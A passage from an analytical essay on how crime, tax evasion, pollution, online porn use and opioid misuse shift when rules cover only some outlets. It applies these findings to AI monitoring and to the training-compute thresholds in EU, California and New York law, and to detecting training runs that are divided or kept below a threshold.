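
Some of the same researchers had run a similar experiment in Medellín the year before. Collazos, García and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing in a high crime environment*, identified 967 hot spots and randomly assigned 384 of them to six months of extra patrols. Police time on those streets rose from about an hour a day to at least 105 minutes, in seven 15-minute visits.

Car thefts fell on the patrolled streets, but the patrols had no direct effect on other crimes. The researchers found no displacement. Car thefts also fell in nearby hot spots, and assaults fell on nearby streets that were not hot spots. The researchers estimated that car thefts fell by about 11% across the city.

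For most crimes, this is poor evidence against displacement. If patrols do not reduce robbery on a street, we cannot tell whether a reduction there would have pushed robbery elsewhere. Car theft is more informative because it fell where the police patrolled and does not seem to have moved to nearby streets.

The results may have differed between the cities because crime was more concentrated in Medellín. According to slides published by the National Academies, 3% of Medellín's streets account for half of its crime, while 2% of Bogotá's account for a quarter. Offenders should find it harder to move when they have fewer good places to choose from. But the cities also differ in other ways, including the strength of Medellín's gangs, and two cities are too few to isolate a cause. Collazos and colleagues conclude that what works in one place may not work in another.

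### Sustained motives

Blattman and colleagues explain the pattern in Bogotá by whether the motive for a crime lasts. A thief who avoids a patrolled street still wants money, while the anger behind a fight fades. The mayor's office attributed 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 to fights, so a large part of the most serious violence could have a short-lived motive.

The Bogotá data give this sensible idea only weak support. The January 2019 draft's estimates imply that the patrols prevented about 50 violent crimes on the patrolled streets and added roughly as many nearby. Nearly all of the estimated citywide fall in violence comes from streets close to those that received city services. Residents barely noticed these repairs and clean-ups, so it is hard to see why they would have prevented so much violence nearby.

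Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, reanalyzed the experiment and found the opposite: marginally significant displacement of violent crime, at the 10% level, and no significant displacement of property crime. Zhong objects that the standard test assumes the patrols had no effect of any kind, on the patrolled streets or anywhere else, so a significant result might reflect an effect on the patrolled streets themselves. Zhong's own test separates that effect from displacement, but it is conservative in some settings and may have missed some movement of property crime.

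Blattman and colleagues cite research in Mexico, where drug trafficking moved to neighboring municipalities when enforcement increased, and an experiment with drunk-driving checkpoints in India, where drunk drivers took other routes. Traffickers have a strong and lasting motive, and drunk drivers still want to get home. Car theft in Medellín is a counterexample to the pattern that crimes with a lasting motive move elsewhere, since people usually steal cars for gain. Tobón says such exceptions can occur when profitable opportunities are concentrated or when offenders respond strongly to the risk of arrest, and that the second condition requires a swift and effective justice system.

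Even people who steal for money do not always look for another target when one is blocked. When the criminologists Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed burglars for a study published in 1984, fewer than half (43%) said they would seek another target if something prevented them from committing a burglary. Some took the setback as a sign of bad luck and stopped for the day. The 43% is not a long-run rate of displacement, because the burglars were only saying what they would do, and one who stops for the day may try again the next week.

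Researchers in Jersey City, New Jersey, designed a study to test whether police crackdowns on drug dealing and prostitution displaced crime. In interviews, some offenders said they had stayed out of other areas because rivals controlled them. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing describes a prostitution market in London that police broke up with street closings and intensive patrols. Many of the women had worked there only because it was an easy way to make money, and they gave up prostitution when it became harder.

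### What the trials could not see

Most of this research covers short periods and short distances. Six or eight months may be too little time for offenders to learn new places or methods. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025), a study of police crackdowns in the Brazilian city of Fortaleza, cites an evaluation of a longer hot spots program in Dallas, which is meant to run for three to five years. The cited result covers only the first year, when violent crime in the targeted places fell by an average of 11% without signs of displacement.

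Evaluators have usually looked for displaced crime within a block or two, about 100 to 150 meters. The Bogotá researchers looked farther but still expected to miss offenders who moved to a profitable street across town. Their survey also suggested that police records contain only about a fifth of all crimes. Residents of patrolled streets were no more likely than others to say they would report a crime, which removes one source of bias.

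Even close to a hot spot, the measurements are less exact than a map suggests. *Outcome Modeling in Design-Based Inference for Spatial Settings* (Sadeghpour and Hartman, 2026) uses the Medellín experiment to illustrate the problem. To estimate the effect at exactly 100 meters, an analyst needs crime levels all the way around a circle of that radius, but the data exist only at certain points, so the analyst has to estimate the rest. Smaller circles have fewer data points near them, so errors are likely to be worst at short distances, where effects are often largest.

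Researchers know far less about the other forms of displacement than about changes of place. CREST found only a few examples of changes in method or in who commits the crime. Some burglars changed their methods after households improved the security of their doors, and pirates changed tactics when ships became better guarded. After the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, bypassing checks or supplying information and access cards. Counting break-ins at the port would not have revealed this change. CREST considers this gap in knowledge important for crimes such as terrorism, in which the choice of target, tactics and recruits matters a great deal.

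### How far the findings apply to AI

Distance hinders a burglar much more than it hinders someone seeking cloud compute. A burglar who moves to another district has to travel there and learn where the exits are, while someone refused by one cloud provider can apply to another from the same desk. In Jersey City, rivals also kept newcomers out, whereas cloud companies compete for customers and have an incentive to make switching easy. The crime figures on changes of place are the most plentiful and the most favorable, with diffusion at 37% and displacement at 23%, but they also depend most on physical distance.

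Switching from a monitored model to an open-weight model on a private machine is a change of method. Guerette and Bowers found signs of this form of displacement in 11 of 49 tests, and signs of diffusion in six. Those numbers are too small to support a forecast, and the tests concerned physical crimes. Still, they are a reason not to apply the more optimistic conclusion from street policing to AI monitoring.

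Users' motives vary as much as offenders' do. A state agency or an organized criminal group that needs AI for a long project is more like the Mexican traffickers than the drinkers outside a bar. It can pay staff to find another route and is likely to move if a reasonable alternative exists. One of Tobón's two exceptions, concentrated opportunities, could apply to the largest training runs but not to fraud with a small downloadable model. The other, sensitivity to arrest, probably does not apply to a user in another country who risks little more than losing an account.

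Casual users should be easier to stop, as some of Bennett and Wright's burglars were. But a chatbot user can try a second service in about a minute, while a burglar has to find and approach another house. The share of users who try again could therefore be well above 43%, and burglary studies can't measure it.

Scattered displacement would also be harder to detect than it was in Bogotá, where researchers had crime records for every street and still could not establish whether patrols had increased crime nearby. Suppose a provider bans 1,000 accounts and half of their owners spread evenly over 50 other services. Each service would gain ten users and hardly notice them among its other customers. If some of the 500 run models at home instead, nobody may have a record of them. Finding no visible rise in risky activity elsewhere would therefore be weak evidence that the banned users had stopped.

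## Natural experiments with rules that covered only some outlets

Some other fields have better records than policing does of what happens outside a rule's coverage. Banks report how much money they hold for foreigners whether or not a tax treaty applies, and satellites measure air pollution on days when ground monitors are off. Researchers in these fields mostly rely on natural experiments, in which a law or a company's decision changes the rules for some people, places or days but not others. Coverage was not assigned at random, so the comparisons need more assumptions than the Bogotá trial did, but they often span whole countries and several years.

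### Tax treaties with some havens

People who evade tax often keep money in countries whose banks don't report it to their home tax authority. In April 2009 the G20, a group of large economies, threatened these tax havens with sanctions unless each signed at least 12 treaties to exchange bank information. All of them agreed within five days, and by the end of the year they had signed more than 300. A complete network would have needed about 11,000. Almost a third of the treaties signed in 2009 were between two havens, which didn't help the countries losing revenue.

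The treaties were also weak where they applied. A government could ask only about a named taxpayer whom it already had good reason to suspect. The United States made 894 such requests from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted it had more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

France and Switzerland reached an agreement of this kind in August 2009. On tapes that later became public, the wealth manager of one of France's richest people suggested moving $160 million out of two undeclared Swiss accounts to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. The money went back to France only after newspapers reported on the tapes.

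Johannesen and Zucman (2014), in *The End of Bank Secrecy?*, tested whether other depositors behaved in the same way. They used quarterly figures, from the end of 2003 to the middle of 2011, for the deposits that residents of more than 200 countries held in 13 havens. They compared, for example, French deposits in Switzerland before and after the French-Swiss treaty with deposits that no treaty covered. A treaty reduced the deposits it covered by about 11%. Some of that money belonged to companies that the treaties did not concern. If tax evaders owned about half of it, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22%.

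Total deposits in havens nevertheless stayed at around $2.7 trillion. Guernsey signed 19 treaties that met the international standard and lost 15% of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60%. When a country signed a treaty with one haven, its residents' deposits rose in havens that had no treaty with that country, but not in those that did.

The estimates allow a rough calculation of how much money moved to other havens. Suppose a haven holds 10% of a country's offshore deposits and signs a treaty with that country. When the analysis weights treaties by the money they cover, the haven loses about 14% of those deposits, or 1.4% of the country's offshore total. The country's deposits in each of the other havens rise by 1.2% on average, which adds up to about 1.1% of the total. Roughly four-fifths of the money that left would then have gone to other havens. The estimated gain is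 imprecise, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

Something other than the treaties, such as a slump in the local financial industry, might have drawn money away from the havens that signed them. To check this, Johannesen and Zucman looked at deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, and found that the treaties had no effect on them. A harder problem is that deposit figures don't reveal whether the owners have started to pay tax. If a French resident declares a Swiss account and leaves the money there, the evasion ends but the figures don't change. Johannesen and Zucman found no sign of this in Swiss data but could not rule it out for other havens.

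### After most havens joined

In 2014 governments agreed on a much broader scheme, the Common Reporting Standard. Banks and other financial firms in participating countries report foreign residents' accounts every year, without waiting for a request. Countries first exchanged this information in 2017. The United States, the world's largest financial center, stayed out and runs its own scheme, which mainly collects information on Americans' accounts abroad.

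*Cross-Border Tax Evasion after the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to late 2017. After a haven passed its reporting law, deposits there fell by 11.9%, or about $46 billion across the sample. Around the time the standard took effect, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion, relative to other countries that were not havens. The increase is larger than the fall, so it can't all be money that left those havens. Still, it occurred in the one major financial center that had not joined the standard. *Hidden Treasures* (Beer, Coelho and Leduc, 2019) used data from 1995 to 2018 and found that automatic exchange of tax information reduced foreign-owned deposits in offshore centers by an average of 25%, much more than exchange on request.

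These results suggest that the new standard worked like the old treaties, only somewhat better. Tax records from Denmark are much more favorable. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency?* (Parrinello 2026) reviews ten years of research on the standard, much of it by the EU Tax Observatory, a research institute. Total offshore wealth has not fallen, but in Denmark the standard may have closed up to 70% of the gap between the tax due on offshore wealth and the tax paid. Most of the money stayed where it was, and the Danish authorities could now see it.

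This matters for AI monitoring because a rule can succeed without a fall in activity. If a cloud provider starts to check its customers and none of them leave, the checks may have failed, or customers may have dropped the projects that would have failed the checks. Counts of customers or chip-hours can't show which happened. The Danish researchers could tell because the tax authority knew both what people owned and what they had declared.

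Parrinello doesn't expect every country to do as well as Denmark. The wealth havens report under the standard is about 40% below independent estimates of their holdings, partly because the standard leaves out some assets. About 9% of the money that left havens between 2013 and 2016 went into British real estate, which banks did not have to report. Governments plan to extend reporting to property and crypto-assets, with the first exchanges due in 2028, more than a decade after that money moved.

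Accounts held through companies are another gap. In data from 16 countries, companies and other entities held only 3% of the reported accounts, but those accounts contained 48% of the wealth. Tax authorities could match between 82% and 96% of individuals' accounts to a taxpayer, but Denmark and Britain could identify the true owners of only 60% of passive entities, which exist just to hold money. A regulator who counted accounts would therefore think the scheme nearly complete. Identity checks on cloud customers could mislead in the same way, since most customers are easy to identify and the few who hide behind other companies may include those who matter most.

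Havens also differed in how strongly they enforced the standard. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2024) used records of bank transfers to Norway and found that people brought significantly more cash home from tax havens after the standard came in. According to Parrinello's account of this research, strong enforcement by a haven increased these transfers by up to 73%, while weak enforcement produced no response.

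### Air monitors with a published calendar

In the United States, counties must keep fine particles in the air below a national limit. Many monitoring sites take a sample only every sixth day, because daily sampling costs about twice as much. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes each year's sampling calendar in advance, so anyone can see which days will count. A county that breaks the limit faces stricter rules for its factories and can lose federal highway money.

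Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images to measure particles near 1,193 of these sites on every day of the cycle from 2001 to 2013. Pollution was about the same on each of the five unmonitored days and 1.6% lower on the monitored one. This dip did not appear at sites that sampled every day, or at monitors for other pollutants that had no legal limit.

Polluters could have produced the gap by moving dirty work from monitored days to the days in between, which would be displacement in time, or by cutting back on monitored days and carrying on as usual otherwise. Zou distinguished these by looking at what happened when a monitor was retired. Pollution rose on the days that the EPA's calendar still marked for monitoring and barely changed on the others. So there is little sign that the schedule had displaced any pollution. It had suppressed less than 0.3% of the total, on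 the one day in six that was monitored.

The gap was more than 7% after months in which a county's particle level had exceeded the annual limit, but it disappeared when the air had recently been clean. Factories don't normally see last month's monitoring results, so Zou suspected that local governments were involved. Cities were 10% more likely to start an air-quality warning, which asks people to drive less and save energy, on a monitored day.

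The larger failure here is that regulators judged a county by readings that understated its usual pollution, most of all when recent particle levels had been high. An AI regulator who inspected data centers on announced dates could be similarly misled, at least about short jobs. A training run lasting several months would still be going when the inspectors arrived.

The gap was smaller where monitoring was more frequent. At sites that sampled every third day, it was below 0.3% and not statistically significant, although Zou found a response at those far from any daily monitor. Zou found no evidence of a response where a monitor that sampled every sixth day stood beside a daily one.

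But someone who controls the monitoring equipment may not need a predictable schedule to avoid detection. Mu, Rubin and Zou, in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, tested whether monitors stopped recording when local officials expected bad air. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on days with pollution alerts. They also examined more than 1,300 monitors across the country and found clusters that behaved similarly in 14 metropolitan areas. AI developers have a comparable opportunity, because they usually run the monitors on their own models and report their own training compute.

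### Age checks that some websites ignored

In January 2023 Louisiana began requiring websites with a substantial amount of pornography to verify that visitors were adults. By 2026, 25 states had such laws. Pornhub, the largest of these sites, checked ages in Louisiana and blocked everyone in most of the other states with these laws. XVideos, a large competitor whose owner is based in the Czech Republic, ignored the laws. Users lost easy access to one service while a very similar one stayed open.

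Lang, Listyg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states that passed age-verification laws with a weighted mix of other states that had followed the same trend beforehand. Over three months, searches for Pornhub fell by 51% and searches for XVideos rose by 48.1%. Searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can hide a user's location, rose by 23.6%. Lang and colleagues conclude that total consumption probably fell, although searches for the word "porn" rose by 4.3%. Their data can't establish a fall in total consumption, because Google reports searches for each term relative to that term's own peak, so the percentage changes can't be added together.

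Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, could measure the total. They used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 Americans whose devices carried tracking software. The software recorded visits even when a person used a VPN, and the researchers knew from the panel which state each person lived in. For every 100 hours that people had spent on the leading adult sites before the restrictions:

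| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Already on sites that never complied | 50 |
| Continued on restricted sites through a VPN | 30 |
| Moved to sites that did not comply | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Only the last three rows concern people whose access changed. Of the 50 hours in those rows, 40 continued in some form, so displacement was about 80%, close to the rough figure for the tax treaties. The total fell by 10%. The researchers found no meaningful shift to obscure sites outside the top 25, which critics of the laws had feared.

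The panel includes only adults, although the laws aim to protect children. Desktop computers make up 87% of its devices, but people mostly watch pornography on phones. The panel's software also doesn't record private browsing. Brown and colleagues argue that the behavior of 18- to 24-year-olds is a useful guide to that of teenagers. That may be true of their skill with VPNs, but a 14-year-old may have less money for a VPN and more to fear from being caught.

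Britain introduced a broader rule on July 25, 2025, with a regulator, Ofcom, to enforce it. Pornhub reported that its British visitors fell by 77% (BBC News, *Pornhub says UK visitors down 77% since age checks came in*). Ofcom's figures showed that visits to adult sites as a whole fell by a third (Tom's Guide, *Age checks in the UK result in a 77% decrease in visits*). That fall may not be comparable with the 10% fall in the United States, because traffic data commonly assign visitors to a country by their internet address, which a VPN changes. In the American panel, such data would have counted the 30 hours that continued through VPNs as stopped, along with the ten that really did stop, and so would have shown a fall of 40%. The real reduction in Britain may therefore have been no larger than the American one.

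Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) provides some direct evidence about children, from a study that tracked the internet use of British children aged 8 to 14. According to Lewis Silkin's *Ofcom warns that tougher action is needed on age assurance* (2026), about 8% tried to reach a pornography site, and half of those reached only sites with age checks, where visits were often very short. But 47% of the pornography services that the children visited had no checks. Ofcom concludes that the checks work on individual services but not yet across the whole system, because users move to sites without them. In a separate survey, only 5% of children said they had used a VPN to get around age restrictions, though some may not have wanted to admit it.

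British coverage has widened since the rule began. In August 2025, 41 of the 100 most popular pornography sites had age checks. By June 2026, 64 did, and another ten restricted access from Britain. The top 100 receive little more than a fifth of British visitors to adult sites, although that category includes some sites that aren't pornographic. About 90% of the busier services had checks, but only a quarter or fewer of those with little traffic did. Ofcom suggests that small sites may struggle with the cost, and that the loss of visitors deters others. A site that ignores the rule can gain visitors from competitors that comply, so ignoring it becomes more profitable as more sites comply. Ofcom has opened 23 investigations, covering 88 adult services, to deter noncompliance.

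### Opioids and a more dangerous substitute

People who switched from Pornhub to XVideos got much the same thing, but people who misused the painkiller OxyContin had a worse alternative when its manufacturer replaced it in 2010 with a version that was harder to abuse. This was a product change, not monitoring, but like partial monitoring it blocked one route and left others open.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the new version came out. The states with the most misuse had the largest increases in heroin deaths, and the increases began immediately. If people had simply stopped, deaths should have fallen most in those states. There was less evidence that total opioid deaths had fallen there relative to other states. Alpert and colleagues suggest that people had moved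 to other opioids, including fentanyl, which is even more dangerous than heroin. They attribute a substantial share of the rise in heroin deaths after 2010 to the new version.

The comparison assumes that the states would otherwise have followed similar paths. Other high-dose painkillers sold at the same time were close substitutes for OxyContin, so it is hard to isolate the effect of one brand. Still, counting the people who stopped would have missed this harm. If half of a drug's users quit and the other half switch to a drug twice as deadly, the number of deaths stays the same.

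States monitor opioids through electronic databases in which pharmacies and doctors can check a patient's prescriptions. They introduced these databases at different times. Balestra, Liebert and colleagues, in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy during the Opioid Epidemic*, found that the databases reduced the supply of prescription opioids. Doctors prescribed to fewer patients but did not change the dose or length of treatment for those they kept. Some long-term users then obtained prescriptions from doctors in other states, and some turned to substitutes.

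The doctors' response may be the most relevant part for AI. A cloud provider that has to check its customers could study the unusual ones carefully, or it could refuse them to avoid the work. Refusal would look like strict compliance, but it would send legitimate customers to providers that check less, along with anyone the provider might otherwise have watched.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Switching cost | Substitute | Was the boundary public? | Did coverage widen? |
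|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax treaties | Low for large fortunes | Almost as good | Yes | Yes, to most havens, but not the United States |
| Air monitors | Low for work that can wait a day | The same work on another day | Yes, a year ahead | Slowly, through more frequent sampling |
| Age checks | Very low | Almost as good | Obvious to anyone who met a check | Yes, to more states and more British sites |
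| OxyContin | High: illegal dealers and a greater risk of death | Similar effect, more dangerous | Obvious to users | Not to the drugs that people moved to |
| Prescription databases | Moderate: a doctor in another state | The same drug | Largely, since states had separate systems | Yes, state by state |

Displacement was heaviest in the two cases where people could easily get nearly the same thing. In the tax case, roughly four-fifths of the money that left went to other havens. In the American age-check case, four-fifths of the affected viewing time continued, mostly on the same sites through VPNs. These shares are far higher than most of the policing studies found, and they fit the rational-choice account better than the low average displacement for street crime does. In the OxyContin case, many users were dependent on opioids and some moved to heroin despite the danger, so a difficult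 or dangerous switch doesn't always prevent displacement. Switching was also easy in the air-monitor case, but displacement was less heavy because local governments needed clean readings on certain days and had no particular reason to make up the lost pollution afterward.

Evaders in the tax and pollution cases benefited from knowing what the rules covered. Some tax havens became able to exchange information by signing a new treaty, and others by changing a domestic law so that an old treaty started to work. Both changes had the same legal force, but new treaties reduced deposits by about 13%, while the changes in domestic law had no detectable effect, presumably because fewer depositors noticed them. Tax authorities could now ask about the money that stayed for this reason. This supports the theoretical case for keeping some coverage unpredictable, but an identity check can't be kept secret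 from the people who have to pass it.

The effect of wider coverage is harder to isolate. The Common Reporting Standard brought in most of the havens that had gained from the treaties, but it also replaced occasional requests with automatic reports. The improvement in Denmark could owe as much to automatic reporting as to wider coverage. The American age-check laws suggest that extending a rule to more places does little by itself when the same large sites keep ignoring it in every new state.

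Researchers probably chose these cases partly because they saw or suspected evasion, so the cases may show more displacement than a typical partial rule causes. The cases also differ from AI in important ways.

Customers who rent computing power, like those who use offshore banks, can be rich, well advised and indifferent to where the service is. But a bank in Hong Kong can accept almost any amount of new money, whereas a large training run needs a data center with thousands of suitable chips free. Customers who lose one provider may have to wait, pay more or settle for less, which should keep displacement below the level in the tax case as long as chips are scarce. Smaller jobs are much less limited by this. A country with plenty of data centers and no customer checks would be the equivalent of the American gap in the Common Reporting Standard.

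Access to models is closer to the age checks, since users can switch easily and some services will not apply the rule. The main difference is that XVideos was a good replacement for Pornhub, whereas unmonitored models may be weaker than the best monitored ones, so a user who needs the strongest model may lose capability by switching. Regulators can also do less later. Ofcom can pursue a website that has no age checks, and governments can add property to a reporting standard, but neither approach works on a model that somebody has already downloaded.

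## Models and records of training runs under compute thresholds

Tax evaders took advantage of boundaries they could see, and a compute threshold is among the easiest boundaries to see. The law sets it as a number, so a developer can calculate before training starts which side of it a model will fall on. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, estimates that developers would know this one to three weeks before the main training run begins, because they plan such large purchases of computing in advance. A developer who wanted to stay below the threshold could therefore change the plan before training began, and outsiders might never find out.

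### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed this threshold. The Commission can impose the same duties on the developer of a model below the threshold if it judges the model equally capable or equivalent in impact.

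California and New York use a threshold ten times higher. The since-revoked US Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the same threshold for its reporting duty.

| Law | Threshold | Duties apply from | What crossing it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | August 2025 | Notification, model evaluations, reduction of systemic risks, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | January 2026 | Transparency duties, with the heaviest reserved for developers with revenue above $500 million |
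| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | January 1, 2027 | A transparency report, with the heaviest duties again reserved for developers above $500 million |

Brookings, a US policy institute, lists safety frameworks, incident reporting, internal governance and whistleblower protections among California's requirements. Companies that only use or host someone else's model are not frontier developers under New York's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

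New York originally defined a large developer as one that spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models, according to a legal commentary on JD Supra. An amendment replaced this with the revenue test, which is hard to game because a company can't easily cut its revenue. But the new test misses a developer that sells little and relies on investors or state funding. Such a developer could train a model using well over 10²⁶ operations and have only the lighter duties.

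The amendment also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, as the law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. The new maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. The fine alone gives such a company little reason either to comply with the law or to redesign a model to avoid it. Bad publicity may be a stronger motive for both.

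### Counting training compute

Developers can estimate training compute from a model's size and the amount of data it learns from. In the usual design of language model, each parameter takes part in about six operations for every token, which is a word or piece of a word, in the training data. Two of these produce the model's prediction, and the other four work out how to correct the parameters afterward. So:

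training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Its training compute was therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³), or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, lists the same figure. That amount is almost four times the EU threshold and about two-fifths of the American one.

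A training run's compute can also be estimated from the hardware. If 10,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, they reach 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators ask for both estimates so they can check one against the other.

Deciding which computation to include is harder. Suppose a developer spends 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 80% of its total, on pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. The rest goes to post-training, which improves the model's reasoning and behavior. The total is about 1.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model crosses the EU threshold only if post-training counts. This split is realistic, since the Chinese company DeepSeek spent roughly 20% of the compute for its R1 model on post-training. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that directly changes the released model's parameters. California's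 law includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

The EU is more lenient toward people who modify a model that somebody else trained. They take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* explains. A third of Llama 3.1's training compute is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the threshold for a new model.

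Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers could exploit ambiguities in the accounting. Any rule that counts some activities and not others gives developers a reason to move work to the uncounted ones, which lowers the reported total without reducing the computing power used.

### Displacement and drift

Displacement here means that a developer changes its plans because of the compute threshold. Drift is the decline over time in the compute needed to train a capable model, which would happen even without a threshold. The two can look very similar because both leave capable models below the threshold.

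Someone comparing only release dates and training compute could mistake the smaller training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 for a response to EU law. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the month the EU's duties took effect, and trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's explanation is that OpenAI did not yet know how to make good use of much more post-training, and competition left it little time to try. GPT-4.5 had also been a disappointment. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes an Epoch AI analyst who believes OpenAI thought it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. The compute comparison also covers only the final training run. Including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5.

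Better algorithms are the best-measured cause of drift. RAND, a US research organization, reports that the compute needed for a fixed level of language-model performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take less than 10²⁵ in about 27 months. However, Erben and colleagues point out that developers have tended to use the saved compute to train larger models. New capabilities therefore usually appear above the threshold and fall below it later as algorithms improve.

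A model can also perform better by using more computation when it answers, which training thresholds don't count. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes a technique that brought a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters up to the level of OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that small would have to train on more than 400 trillion tokens to reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. But o3-mini was probably below the threshold too, so this example doesn't show an uncovered model matching a covered one. In the paper's other example, which is more worrying for regulators, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. DeepSeek's published figures for the underlying V3 model, which used 37 billion parameters for each of 14.8 trillion training tokens, imply about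 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training, a third of the EU threshold. Later training added to that, though probably not enough to reach the threshold.

Developers can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. *AI Distillation Attacks*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, explains that this can help a company approximate the stronger model without a matching investment in research or compute. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developer MiniMax of large-scale distillation, according to CNAS (2026), another think tank. New York's original law explicitly covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million in compute. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports, and California's law has no explicit provision for distillation.

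A company's training records could be identical whether it distills a model to save money, which contributes to drift, or to avoid legal duties, which is displacement.

A compute threshold can lose coverage as models below it become more capable, even if no developer changes its plans to avoid the law. Suppose 20 models can perform some dangerous task this year, and 18 of them are above the threshold. Two years later, 60 models can do it, and 24 are above the threshold. The regulator now oversees 24 of these models instead of 18, but the share it covers has fallen from 90% to 40%.

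### Is there a cluster below the line?

If developers were trimming training runs to avoid duties, there should be unusually many models just below 10²⁵ FLOP and unusually few just above. Drift would not produce this pattern, so finding it would suggest displacement. Economists who study taxation use a similar test when they look for unusually many people with incomes just below the point where a higher rate begins. Nobody appears to have published such a test for AI models.

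The public data are too poor for a convincing test of whether developers cluster their training runs just below a compute threshold. Epoch AI searched developers' releases, benchmark rankings and the most-downloaded open models, and by mid-2025 had found 33 models it estimated at 10²⁵ FLOP or more. It could not confidently place another 22 on either side of that threshold. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI infers some of the figures from benchmark scores. For models with known compute, this method was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error of that size could put a model trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP anywhere from about 4 × 10²⁴ to 2 × 10²⁵. Even if 20 developers had all stopped at exactly 9 × 10²⁴, the estimates could fall on both sides of the 10²⁵ threshold and hide the cluster.

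A single judgment can also determine which side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold a model falls on. The developer of Inflection-2.5 said it had used 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI listed the model at 10²⁵ FLOP because it performed better than an earlier Inflection model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP.

The figures are limited evidence, but they show no sign of avoidance. The list gives numbers for 25 of the 33 models, and six of these are between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just above the EU's threshold, where a developer trying to avoid its duties would least want to be. But all six came out before those duties took effect, so a proper test would need the same information for later years.

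There were even fewer models to study above 10²⁶ FLOP. By mid-2025, Epoch AI's list had only two with estimates above that level, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, and it labeled the Claude Opus 4 estimate speculative. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (May 2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with 10 or 80 in alternative scenarios. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028.

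Regulators could run a test if there were more models and they could use confidential figures from developers on both sides of the legal threshold. They could compare the pattern at that threshold, 10²⁵, with the pattern at 3 × 10²⁵, which has no legal significance. They could also compare developers who sell in the EU with those who don't. If a gap appeared only at the legal threshold, only after developers knew about the threshold, and only among developers it affected, it would be hard to attribute to better algorithms.

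### Detecting hidden or divided training runs

A developer could also break the law by dividing a large run among several accounts or providers, or by disguising it as other work. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, argue that cloud providers could detect this if they cooperated. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten providers can host the largest training runs.
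- These providers record the hardware, duration and network traffic of each large job.
- They know who their customers are.
- They share information about large jobs with each other or with a regulator.
- The developer wants to finish training within about 18 months.

The proposed method is designed to flag too much. A provider marks a job as possible training if its total computation, its speed, or the capacity of the connections between its machines is large. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest marking jobs from 10²⁴, because jobs far below the threshold can together exceed it. Software then combines each customer's jobs over every possible period and flags the customer for inspection if the total or the rate is high enough. Disguising a job has limited use, because a developer can add fake activity but can't remove the computation that training requires.

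Seferis and Fist conclude that the method would catch every type of evasion they consider except a future form of training whose parts hardly needed to communicate. They don't expect to make evasion impossible, but they count the method as a success if it forces a secret run to take three years or more, by which time other developers will have moved ahead.

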